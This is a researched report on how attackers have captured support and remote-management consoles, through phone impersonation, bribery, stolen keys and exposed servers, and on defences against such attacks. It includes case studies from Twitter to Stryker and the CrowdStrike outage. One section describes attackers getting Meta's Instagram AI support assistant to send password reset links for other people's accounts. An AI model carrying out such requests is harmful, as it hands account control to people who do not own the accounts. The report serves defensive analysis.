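### Deception, bribery and theft

Attackers usually begin by choosing an employee or contractor who probably has the access they want, and learning the person's name, job and colleagues from sites such as LinkedIn. Some then phone the help desk, pretending to be the employee, and ask for a reset. Others pretend to be the help desk and phone the employee about a faulty connection or an overdue security upgrade.

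In the second version, the caller sends the employee to a copy of the company's login page, and the attackers copy whatever the employee types there into the real one. If the real page requires a code, the caller asks for that too. Once inside, the attackers use the internal tools' intended functions, such as resetting a password or looking up a customer.

Some attackers bribe support staff instead of deceiving them. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support contractors outside the United States to copy customers' data, so they could impersonate Coinbase and trick those customers out of their money. The breach affected 69,461 people. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. A stricter login would not have helped, because the contractors were authorized to log in.

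Attackers can also get in without dealing with any employee, by stealing a support password or key or by finding a flaw that gives them a support account. Detailed public reports describe four break-ins between 2020 and 2024, and only the one at Twitter definitely involved deception.

### Four employees at Twitter

On 15 July 2020, posts on the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies promised to double any bitcoin that people sent. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because it supervised some of those companies. Cooley (2020) summarises its findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*.

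The attackers called Twitter employees and claimed to work in the company's IT department. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* adds that a 17-year-old led the group. Four employees gave up their login details. When the attackers entered these on the real site, Twitter sent the employees its usual requests for a second login step, and some employees responded. The attackers could then use Twitter's internal administrative tools to take over accounts with millions of followers.

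The attackers made just over $118,000. Coinbase and three other cryptocurrency companies limited the losses by blocking transfers to the attackers' addresses. The regulator was more worried about what someone could have done with the same access during an election. It found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and monitoring, and no chief information security officer.

### One support account at Verkada

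Verkada's customers watch and control their cameras through a website called Command, which the company's support staff also used. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), an intruder took over a support account with "Super Admin" rights on 8 March 2021 and could reach more than 150,000 live cameras. The complaint attributes the breach to a flaw in the customer support server, which Verkada had left exposed during a scheduled update, and does not allege that the intruder deceived anyone.

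The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners in their cells, copied several gigabytes of data, and ran commands on Verkada customers' cameras. After some hours the intruder told the press. Verkada learned of the break-in when a news organisation asked it for comment.

The account could reach 150,000 cameras, but the intruder opened thousands of them, according to Verkada's internal investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports that the company said it had no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras of 97 customers. That would be less than 1% of the more than 12,000 businesses it supplies, but the other customers were safe only because the intruder did not choose to look at their cameras.

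A few weeks earlier, in February 2021, a consulting firm had warned Verkada of serious gaps in, among other things, its control of administrator rights and its monitoring of accounts.

### Twenty-five minutes at Okta's contractor

In January 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the network of Sitel, a contractor that provided support staff for Okta. Okta noticed on 20 January, when someone tried to add a new password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from an unfamiliar location. The engineer did not accept the login request that followed, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the first alert.

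But the attackers could also control the engineer's computer remotely, and it was already logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

Customers heard nothing for two months, until Lapsus$ published screenshots. Okta then said the attack might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. It had counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel engineer had opened over five days. In April, after a forensic investigation, Okta reduced the number to two. The attackers had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and had not managed to reset a password or change any settings.

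Okta partly credited its support tool, which did not let engineers create or delete users or download customers' databases. This is fair, but it does not explain why the attackers reset no passwords, since helping with resets was part of the engineers' job. The attackers may have run out of time.

Okta's reports do not explain how Lapsus$ first got into Sitel. The group was known for deceiving help desks and for offering to pay insiders, so either is possible, but Okta published no evidence of deception or bribery.

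### A stolen key and the US Treasury

On 2 December 2024, BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity in the hosted version of its Remote Support product. Attackers had obtained an API key, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a username and password. They used the key to reset passwords in some customers' copies of the product, according to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government. The attack affected 17 customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

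One of them was the US Treasury. In a letter quoted in The Stack's *US Treasury breached after BeyondTrust API key leaked*, a Treasury official wrote that the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, remotely access employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions against Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, for his part in the break-in.

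There is no public evidence that anyone at BeyondTrust or the Treasury was tricked. The key belonged to BeyondTrust's infrastructure, so Treasury employees received no suspicious call or email to report.

### The second call to Odido

Phone deception became much more common after the Twitter attack, and a case from February 2026 shows how hard it is to resist. A man who claimed to work in IT called customer service at Odido, a Dutch telecom company. The call raised suspicions, and Odido warned its staff about possible fraud. But a second call succeeded the next day, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026).

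A caller told a company employee that he had to solve a problem, which required logging in to an internal system. Police told Dutch reporters that he used so much of the company's jargon that the employee believed he was a colleague. Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026) reports that the employee then entered a username and password on a copied login page and passed on the verification code.

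The attackers who hacked Odido took the data of some 6.2 million people, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026). Darroch attributes the theft to the group ShinyHunters, which demanded €1 million (*Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack*, 2026). The customers' details later appeared online.

*How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) lists Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral as victims of similar calls. In August 2026, an employee of the security company ReliaQuest also handed over a password. ReliaQuest calls this an attempted breach and disputes ShinyHunters' claim to have got further (Markovic, 2026, *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*).

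Attackers also get around company phones and passwords. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarises Google's research on a group that calls employees on their personal mobiles, which the employer's security software cannot monitor, and makes the help desk's real number appear as the caller's. The group has used at least five names, apparently to hide how many companies it has robbed and to keep its negotiations separate.

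Other callers target executives and steal their Microsoft 365 sessions, according to Markovic's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026). A session is the record that someone has already logged in, so an attacker who has it may not need the password. These attackers connect through home internet lines, which makes their logins look less suspicious.

### AI voices and an AI assistant

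A computer can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. The security consultant Jessica Barker says in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) that 12 seconds of audio, and sometimes only five, can be enough. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of security chiefs reported at least one deepfake incident in the previous year. Gartner responded by urging companies to verify people more thoroughly, according to *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026).

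Whittaker, who has interviewed hacking groups over several years, writes that the most successful phone hackers do not use AI. The hacker in the Odido recording used his own voice. In September, Dutch police published a reconstruction of the call that included his voice, hoping someone would recognise him.

These accounts are compatible. An "incident" in the survey could be an unsuccessful attack, and it could be a fake video of a chief executive asking for a payment rather than a call to a help desk. A cloned voice is most useful when the victim knows the person being imitated. Employees of large companies have often never spoken to the IT technician who calls, so a confident stranger who uses the right vocabulary is just as convincing. Whittaker does expect AI to make such calls easier for less skilled hackers.

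Attackers have also talked their way past an AI support assistant, which Meta used to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. From about 17 April 2026, they asked it to email them password reset links for other people's accounts, and it did. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, and hackers reportedly sold some of the stolen accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

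Whittaker writes that the hackers tricked the chatbot. Meta disputes this in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, writing that the assistant "worked properly" and that, because of a bug, separate code had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but its explanation is plausible. The attackers apparently didn't need a clever story, and comparing the email address with the one on the account would have been a better safeguard than a more suspicious chatbot.

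Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, about six weeks after the attacks began. The attacks affected an average of over 450 accounts a day, but the true number may be lower because Meta also counted some resets that the real owners may have requested. Human support staff might have noticed hundreds of similar requests a day, or at least taken longer to fulfil them. Accounts with a second login step were safe because attackers could not open them with a new password alone.

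### Why most of these attacks ended in theft

Most of these attackers wanted money, and stealing data is a convenient way to get it. Google examined 18 bitcoin wallets belonging to the group that called people on their personal mobiles, and found payments worth about $10.7 million from roughly the first four months of 2026. A thief who copies data quietly can also keep using the stolen access, as the SolarWinds spies could. The Treasury intruder looked at documents, as a spy would, and had the same reason to stay unnoticed.

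The profit motive cannot be the whole explanation, because the Kaseya attackers disabled their victims' computers for money. And in April 2025, attackers broke into the British retailer Marks & Spencer through what its chairman later described to members of parliament as "sophisticated impersonation" involving another company. They used ransomware, and the retailer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit.

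The captured console's capabilities mattered at least as much. Twitter's tools controlled accounts, and the Odido employee's login gave access to customer records. An attacker could have locked people out of Twitter or perhaps corrupted Odido's records, but neither console is known to have had a command for wiping users' phones.

Verkada came much closer to losing its devices. Its intruder could run commands on the cameras, which is often enough to delete software a camera needs, though the complaint does not specify which commands the account allowed. If it allowed enough, the same break-in could have disabled a large part of the 150,000 cameras. In December 2020, another intruder had broken into an old server for building the cameras' firmware and used it to flood other internet addresses with traffic, among other things. Verkada's logs were so poor that investigators could not tell whether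 this intruder had also viewed or copied data on the server. If Verkada still used that server, a more ambitious attacker might have tried to tamper with updates, as happened at SolarWinds.

The Treasury intruder controlled employees' workstations and could presumably have deleted files or installed a wiper, at least on those machines. The Okta attackers would have needed another step, such as resetting the login of a customer's administrator. With that login, they might have reached the MDM console and wiped the customer's laptops and phones, much as the Stryker attackers did once they had an administrator's account. A support tool with no wipe command can therefore still lead to a mass wipe if it can reset the login of someone who can wipe devices.

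### Training or narrower tools

Cooley concludes from the Twitter case that companies must regularly train employees to recognise such attempts, because the attackers got past the second login step by deceiving people. Training probably prevents some break-ins. Someone at Odido was evidently suspicious of the first call, and attacks that fail for this reason are seldom reported, so the public record understates how often training works.

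Attackers can keep calling. If well-trained employees recognise 95% of fraudulent calls and each call is independent, attackers who call 20 employees have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one login. Odido's staff had received a specific warning the day before, and ReliaQuest's employee worked for a security company. Many training courses concentrate on email, but Page cites a finding by Verizon that calls combined with text messages have a 40% higher success rate.

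Imber (2026) argues in *Your Service Desk Agents Can't Out-Talk an AI* that help-desk staff can no longer rely on an impostor sounding suspicious. His employer sells identity checks to help desks, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The Odido call still supports it, even though the voice was human, because the caller sounded exactly like a colleague.

Training employees to spot suspicious callers would also not have helped at Verkada and BeyondTrust, where the attackers deceived nobody as far as is known. Nor would it stop a bribed contractor, who already knows that selling data is wrong. The Justice Department did criticise Verkada for not training its employees in security rules and practices. But the only training among the measures it said would have prevented the breach or reduced the damage was teaching engineers and developers to update settings safely. Those measures also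 included limiting privileged access to as few accounts as possible.

Support tools with less access limit the damage an attacker can do, however the attacker got in. After its own incident, Okta restricted what support engineers could see and made their use of the tool visible in customers' logs. It also took over managing contractors' computers and ended its contract with Sitel. A company can go further by letting support staff into a customer's tenant only while that customer has an open request, but staff will then sometimes lack the access they need to solve an urgent problem.

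Stronger identity checks work against deception because they don't depend on the employee's judgement. Some login methods don't work on a copied page, and would probably have stopped the attackers at Twitter and Odido even though the employees believed the caller. A simpler rule is to hang up and call the IT department back on a number from the company's own directory. This costs nothing and defeats a faked caller ID, but employees need training to remember it under pressure.

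Wes would demand independent evidence only for requests with serious consequences, such as registering a new login device, because checking every request thoroughly would slow the business down. Good evidence is hard to find when the caller really has lost a phone, and a photo of a driving licence is less convincing than it used to be. In September 2026 Whittaker reported a breach of more than 150 million licence photos from the United States and Canada. A company could require the few administrators who can wipe a whole fleet of devices to visit the office or have a manager who knows them confirm their identity, and accept that they may be locked out for a day.

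## What determines how many devices are lost and how long they stay down

Even a captured console needs time to disable a large fleet, and during that time the operator may be able to stop it. A simple formula gives a first estimate of the damage:

devices lost = min(N, r × T)

N is the console's reach, meaning the number of devices it controls. The rate r is the number of devices per minute on which the console carries out the attacker's commands, and T is the time in minutes from the first command until the operator locks the attacker out. "Min" means the smaller of the two values, since an attacker can't disable more than N devices. The loss depends only on r and T if the operator locks the attacker out before the commands reach the whole fleet, and only on N otherwise.

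### Fifteen minutes at Stryker

BleepingComputer's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* reports that attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, an average of about 444 a minute. At that rate, Stryker would have lost about 6,700 devices, or 8% of the reported total, if it had locked the attackers out after 15 minutes, and about 26,700 if it had done so after an hour. Halving the rate would have saved as many devices as halving the reaction time.

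These numbers depend on one unnamed source, and the security company SOCRadar notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of the attack. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, and nobody has published a minute-by-minute record. A KrebsOnSecurity (2026) source described a remote wipe "against all connected devices", which sounds more like a single burst. If so, the three hours may mostly be the time the phones and laptops took to connect and collect their commands, and a lockout after 15 minutes would have saved few of them unless Stryker had also cancelled the pending wipes. If the attackers instead began with a small test and then sped up, the same lockout would have saved nearly every device.

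Modems went offline at an uneven rate during the Viasat attack. The attackers spent three to four hours sending out the wiper, an average of roughly 170 to 250 modems a minute. But Viasat saw only a gradual decline at first, and then large numbers of modems dropped off within about 45 minutes. If nearly all the losses fell in those 45 minutes, the rate was 900 to 1,000 a minute. An operator who used the early losses to estimate how much time was left would have greatly overestimated it.

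T can also be longer than the time it takes to notice the attack, because the operator has to be able to respond. Stryker wrote that its teams had worked "to not only regain access but to remove the unauthorized party", which suggests that the company's own administrators were locked out of their systems at some point.

### Commands that have already left the console

The formula treats lockout as the end of the attack, which is wrong if the attacker has sent commands in advance. At Kaseya, encryption began at 12:30 p.m., and the order for MSPs to switch off their servers came at about 2 p.m. Huntress saw suspicious procedures running as early as 1:09 a.m., almost 13 hours before that order and around the time an unfamiliar device registered on one of the servers. This early activity may have been only a test or preparation.

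A timer gives the attacker this advantage because victims usually notice the damage rather than the commands. At the rate reported for Stryker, commands with a three-hour timer would reach all 80,000 devices before the first one failed. Locking the attacker out would then save none of them, even if the operator did it the moment the first screen went blank. To save the remaining devices, the operator would have to send a second command cancelling the first before their timers ran out.

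An attack can also destroy more devices than the console can command. NotPetya entered Maersk through a single computer and destroyed tens of thousands because it could spread without using the update channel. By contrast, the SolarWinds attackers exploited only about 100 of the 18,000 customers they could have reached. The formula therefore works best when an attacker wants to disable everything and can do so only through the console.

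### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a mistake at the American security company CrowdStrike showed how many computers one remote update could disable, even without an attacker. CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches each computer for signs of an intrusion. The company regularly sends the sensors new detection rules over the internet. One file of rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to an early estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at hospitals and airlines.

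CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and the sensor crashed Windows when it tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 values.

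According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows computers that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during that period could receive it. On average, CrowdStrike's mistake disabled about 109,000 computers a minute, roughly 245 times the rate reported for Stryker.

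The 78 minutes are a useful benchmark for T because CrowdStrike was in a much better position than the victim of an attack. Its staff still controlled the console, knew what they had just sent out, and had no intruder working against them. At the average rate, Stryker would have lost about 34,700 devices if it had needed 78 minutes to lock out its attackers.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not apply these precautions to the rule files, which were supposed to reach customers quickly when a new kind of attack appeared. A customer who had delayed the latest sensor could therefore still receive the faulty rules if their sensor was recent enough to use them.

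After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending rule files to larger and larger groups of computers, waiting after each group to check for crashes. It also let customers decide when and where to install the files. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first group containing 1% of the computers that crashed, the mistake would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company also corrected the count, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, expanded its tests, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

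### The incidents side by side

The table includes SolarWinds for its reach, although the attackers there used their access to spy.

| Incident | Reach | Devices or firms hit | Time taken | Means and length of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update | About 100 organisations exploited | Infected versions released from March to June | Agencies disconnected Orion and searched for other ways in |
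| Kaseya, 2021 | About 25 businesses per captured MSP, on average | Up to 60 MSPs and about 1,500 businesses | About two hours to distribute the ransomware, which started at 12:30 | Server patch after nine days; key for all victims after about three weeks |
| Viasat, 2022 | Not published; the whole network had 110,000 to 120,000 modems | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | Three to four hours, with the main drop in about 45 minutes | Updates by satellite, technicians' visits and nearly 30,000 new modems shipped in five weeks |
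| CrowdStrike, 2024 (no attacker) | Not published | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Repairs by hand, with automated help from the fourth day; about 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Stryker, 2026 | Not published | Nearly 80,000 devices, according to one source | Three hours | Devices set up again; most factories running after two to three weeks, all systems after about four |

Companies seldom publish how many devices a console controls, so reach is the hardest column to fill in. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the Stryker attackers stopped because they ran out of devices or because someone stopped them.

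### Why repair is slow

Operators normally repair broken devices through the management plane, but after these incidents they often could not. Stryker first had to regain control of its console from the attackers. Kaseya's customers still had their servers but could not trust them until they had installed the patch and cleared any queued ransomware jobs. Singapore's education ministry removed Mobile Guardian from its pupils' devices.

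Viasat and CrowdStrike had a different problem because the broken devices could not receive a repair. Viasat wrote that its network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but this did not help customers whose modems had lost the software needed to connect.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had received it had already saved it to disk. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes as being stuck in "reboot loops". A computer in such a loop had little chance to download the corrected file, and at first people had to repair the machines by hand. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions and scripts.

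Restoring devices by hand is far slower than disabling them from a console. Attackers reportedly wiped 80,000 devices at Stryker in three hours. A company with 400 technicians, each able to restore 20 devices a day, would need ten working days to restore that many. Recovery is considerably faster if employees can set up their own laptops, but only after the company has regained a management service for the laptops to join.

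This arithmetic also helps explain why the largest outage in the table had one of the shortest recoveries. The 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage belonged to many organisations, whose IT departments could all work at the same time. The computers still had their data and needed only a small repair. Viasat's modems were in homes and wind farms across Europe, where there was usually no technician, and the replacements had to pass through distributors. Recovery time probably depends more on how many devices there are per person able to repair them, and on how far away those people are, than on the total number of devices.

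CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. The 97% figure includes computers that never crashed, so it overstates the recovery among those that did. Even if CrowdStrike's entire fleet had been only the 8.5 million computers that crashed, 3% of it would be 255,000 machines, and the fleet was presumably larger.

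A second way to reach a device can make recovery much faster. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July and had helped Microsoft develop a quicker fix for computers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A cloud operator can generally access the disk of a virtual computer that won't start, while an IT department can't do this with a laptop in an employee's home. Enercon reconnected some of its wind turbines over the mobile network without waiting for new satellite modems. The second route has to be independent of the captured console, or the attackers may be able to use it too.

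Losses also continue after the devices are restored. Stryker prioritized its ordering and shipping systems and the production lines that patients needed most. TechCentral.ie's *Stryker restores most manufacturing after cyberattack* (2026) reports that most factories were running again about two weeks after the attack. But the company was still behind on hospital beds in July, because a factory that has been idle for weeks needs time to make up the lost output.

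### Do uniform systems fail together?

Security experts worried about simultaneous failure long before these incidents. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the world depended too heavily on Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate they cited ran on more than 97% of personal computers. They compared this to a farming monoculture, where one disease can destroy the entire crop. Spare computers protect a company against random faults, but not against an attack that also works on the spares. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

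A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity costs money, because a company with several kinds of computer has to buy, maintain and write software for each. He pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because it is cheaper, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

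Schneier (2010), a co-author of the report, later accepted part of this criticism in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought that a single system set up by experts could be much safer than two that their administrators understood less well. He also noted that computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

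A device's own defences offer much less protection against an attack through the management plane. A worm has to get past each computer's defences, but a management agent will carry out a wipe command whatever firewall the device has. The Viasat attackers disabled at least a third of the modems on the network, while Storm infected at most about 1% of its possible victims.

Using a mix of operating systems doesn't always limit the losses either. The CrowdStrike outage spared Mac and Linux computers, so a company that ran Linux on half its servers would have kept that half running. But Stryker lost both laptops and phones, because Intune can manage several operating systems from one console. If Stryker had run Windows on only half its devices, the console could still have reached the other half.

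For remote management, the more relevant kind of diversity is dividing the fleet between separate consoles. Schneier objected that a mixed network is less secure because an attacker can choose the weakest part. Suppose each console has a 5% chance of being captured in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one console has a 5% chance of losing all its devices. If it divides them equally between two consoles, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.25% (0.05²), but the chance of losing at least half rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). The expected loss is 5% of the fleet in both cases.

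Schneier is therefore right that a second console makes some breach more likely, and if the administrators are less skilled at running it, the expected loss rises too. Two consoles are still better for an organisation that could survive losing half its devices but not all of them, such as a hospital. This benefit requires the consoles to be independent. If administrators sign in to both through the same login service, an attacker who takes over that service can capture both at once.

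## Keeping attackers out of the management plane

Attackers have entered management planes through exposed web pages, valid passwords, stolen keys, infected updates and deceived employees. A defence that would have stopped one of these attacks often would not have stopped another, so operators need several defences.

### Taking consoles off the open internet

In June 2023 CISA's *BOD 23-02* ordered US civilian federal agencies to stop leaving management interfaces open to the public internet. The order covers the pages and connections through which administrators control routers, firewalls, VPN equipment and similar devices. An agency has 14 days after learning of an exposed interface to make it reachable only from inside its own network or to put a separate access check in front of it. CISA prefers the second option, in which administrators log in to a gateway before they can reach the device's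 own login page. Under the accompanying guidance, the gateway should be separate from the device so that it still protects the device if the management interface has a flaw.

Either measure would probably have stopped the Kaseya attackers, who got in through a faulty page that any visitor could open. An MSP can't hide its server completely, because clients' computers have to connect to it, but the MSP could in principle have closed that page to strangers. CISA's order would not have required this, because it applies only to federal agencies and its list of devices does not include RMM servers. The order also excludes portals for managing cloud services, such as Intune, which the Stryker attackers used. A customer can't take a cloud console off the internet, so the nearest equivalent is to accept administrators' logins only from the company's own network.

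Taking a console off the internet also makes any remaining route to it more valuable to attackers. Skylogic's administrators seem to have reached the Viasat management servers through a VPN, which would have met the minimum standard in CISA's order, but the attackers got in through that VPN. In a February 2026 fact sheet, the FBI and other agencies warned that state-backed attackers were breaking into networks through VPN gateways, firewalls and routers that their makers no longer supported. That same month, CISA told federal agencies to report all such devices by 5 May and phase them out, with deadlines spread over 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

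The security company Censys examined roughly 1,300 internet-facing machines at more than 50 federal organisations and found hundreds of devices with exposed management interfaces. Paganini (2023) reported this in *Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces*, two weeks after CISA issued its 2023 order, and called the devices clearly non-compliant. But the order's 14-day deadline runs from when an agency learns of a particular device, so some devices may still have been within it. Censys sells internet scanning, so it benefits from alarming results. Its count also doesn't measure whether closing these interfaces later prevented any break-ins.

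### A separate management network

CISA recommends going further by moving management interfaces to an isolated network that carries no other traffic. Administrators can enter it through a "jump box", a closely guarded computer that is the only way in. An intruder on the company's ordinary network then can't reach the consoles.

The Viasat attackers needed only a few hours to get from the VPN to the servers that commanded the modems. A jump box might have stopped them, but only if its login was different from the VPN's, since otherwise the stolen password would have worked on both.

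An isolated network should also restrict outgoing connections. SUNBURST arrived in a genuine update, so blocking incoming traffic would not have kept it out, but the spies could not have used it without outgoing connections.

### The baseline since Stryker

The attack on Stryker shifted official advice from protecting networks towards protecting accounts. On 14 March, three days after the wipes, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on securing Intune. On 18 March, CISA urged US organisations to follow it and to apply the same principles to other vendors' products. Both recommend giving administrators only the rights their jobs need, using logins that resist phishing, and requiring a second administrator's approval for dangerous actions.

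Microsoft and Stryker contributed to CISA's alert, so its advice probably reflects what went wrong at Stryker. However, the alert does not identify which protection was missing, and companies do not have to follow the advice. Neither document gives figures on how many attacks these measures prevent.

Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* calls the recommendations critical but argues that they do not fully address the wider architecture. "Tier 0" is the industry's term for the systems that control everyone's access, such as the servers that check employees' logins, which companies are supposed to guard most strictly. The argument for including Intune is sound, because someone who controls it can install software on the laptops of the people who run the login servers. Treating Intune as an ordinary help-desk tool therefore leaves a way around the strictest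 protections.

### Logins that a copied page can't capture

A caller can talk an employee into giving up a password and a verification code, but a phishing-resistant login leaves the employee with nothing useful to give up. When an administrator registers a security key, usually a small USB device, the key creates a secret tied to the web address of the real login page. At each login, the page sends a random challenge, and the key signs it only if the browser is at that address. A copied page has a different address, so attackers get no signature to pass on to the real page.

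This would probably have stopped the Viasat attackers as well as the callers at Twitter and Odido, if a password alone was enough for the VPN at Viasat, as Slowik's account suggests. It would not have helped at Kaseya or against the N-central intruders of 2026, because in both cases the attackers used flaws that let them skip the login. A help desk that registers a new key for any convincing caller would also undo the protection.

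Attackers can also steal the session after login, for example with malware that copies the token the service uses to identify a logged-in browser. Microsoft therefore recommends asking administrators to log in again when they take on extra privileges or do something sensitive.

Programs are another gap, because they can't press a button on a security key. Companies let some programs send commands to Intune using stored credentials, and anyone who steals these gets the program's rights. The intruder at the US Treasury got in with a stolen BeyondTrust credential of this kind. Microsoft advises restricting who can grant rights to programs. *Hardening Intune*, a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, lists a review of programs with access among its first-day tasks.

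### Administrators' computers

TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* describes a weak setup in which administrators control Intune from their everyday laptop, with 40 browser tabs open and extensions of doubtful origin. TrustedSec sells help with such problems, but the risk is clear. If a tab or extension infects the laptop, the attacker gains access to a machine that can command the whole fleet.

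Microsoft recommends dedicated computers with stricter security settings for the most powerful accounts. If a company also blocks those accounts from logging in on any other computer, attackers can't use a stolen password without access to a dedicated one. This might have prevented the break-in at Okta's contractor Sitel, unless the attackers could have reached a dedicated computer too.

TrustedSec's guide schedules dedicated computers for the second to fourth week, after steps that need less testing, and tells companies to set up redundancy for them. A dedicated computer enrolled in the same Intune tenant as the rest of the fleet can receive the same wipe command, so without redundancy a company could lose the machines it needs to regain control.

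### Privileges that expire

An administrator who occasionally wipes a lost phone doesn't need the right to do so all the time. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets a company assign a role that has no effect until the administrator activates it for a limited time. If an administrator activates the role for two hours a week, the account has those rights for about 1.2% of the time. TrustedSec warns that if the role is permanent, an attacker who steals a session has the role's rights at any hour.

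The 1.2% figure exaggerates the benefit, because an intruder who controls the account can also activate the role if doing so takes only a click. If activation requires the security key, the intruder has to wait for the real administrator to activate the role, or steal a session at the right moment. A colleague who is monitoring activation requests may also notice one made in the middle of the night.

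Microsoft also recommends limiting each role to certain devices, such as those in one region. This reduces the number of devices an account can reach, but it does not restrict a Global Administrator, who can change the rules. The Stryker attackers reportedly created a Global Administrator account. Limits on help-desk roles would have made no difference after that, so a company should first reduce the number of accounts that can create a Global Administrator.

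### Contractors' access

Attackers have repeatedly used access held by outside firms, as at Viasat, Okta and Coinbase. A company can require contractors to use the same security keys and controlled computers as its own administrators, and end their access when the job ends. These rules would not have stopped the bribed contractors at Coinbase, but narrower access would have given them less data to sell.

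Large customers can write these requirements into contracts. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive on prioritising security updates. The directive does not apply to contractors, but it told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or operate their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A dentist's office has much less bargaining power with its MSP, and often can't judge whether the MSP follows the rules it agreed to.

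### Building the same software twice

None of these customer-side measures would have kept SUNBURST out of the Orion updates, because the attackers inserted it on SolarWinds' build server. SolarWinds compiled each release in one place, so it had no second build to compare it with.

*Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (SolarWinds, 2022) describes a first repair that the company made in January 2021. SolarWinds began tracing each compiled program back to the fingerprints of its source files and comparing those with the files its developers had stored. The source file that the attackers swapped in would have had the wrong fingerprint.

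The company then designed a new system that builds everything in two separate environments. Developers use the standard one every day, while the other is cut off from the internet, receives its jobs through a monitored internal channel, and is open to hardly anyone. Each environment signs a record of every step it performs. The records go into a shared database, where SolarWinds can check whether the same source code produced the same files in both environments.

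An attacker who tampers with one build causes a mismatch unless they also break into the sealed environment and make an identical change there. The new system also creates a machine for each task and destroys it afterwards, so a program couldn't sit on a build server for months as SUNSPOT did. Developers don't control how the system checks what they build, because SolarWinds had more than 500 engineers and didn't want the checks to depend on the honesty of each one.

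The comparison works only if two untampered builds are identical, and often they aren't. Some build tools write the current time into the file, so builds of the same source code at 12:01 and 12:02 have different fingerprints. SolarWinds could remove the timestamps from its Java components but could not make its Windows installers reproducible, so for one product it compares the Java components inside the installer. It considers this sufficient because those components contain all the code that runs, but an attacker might still be able to add something elsewhere in the installer.

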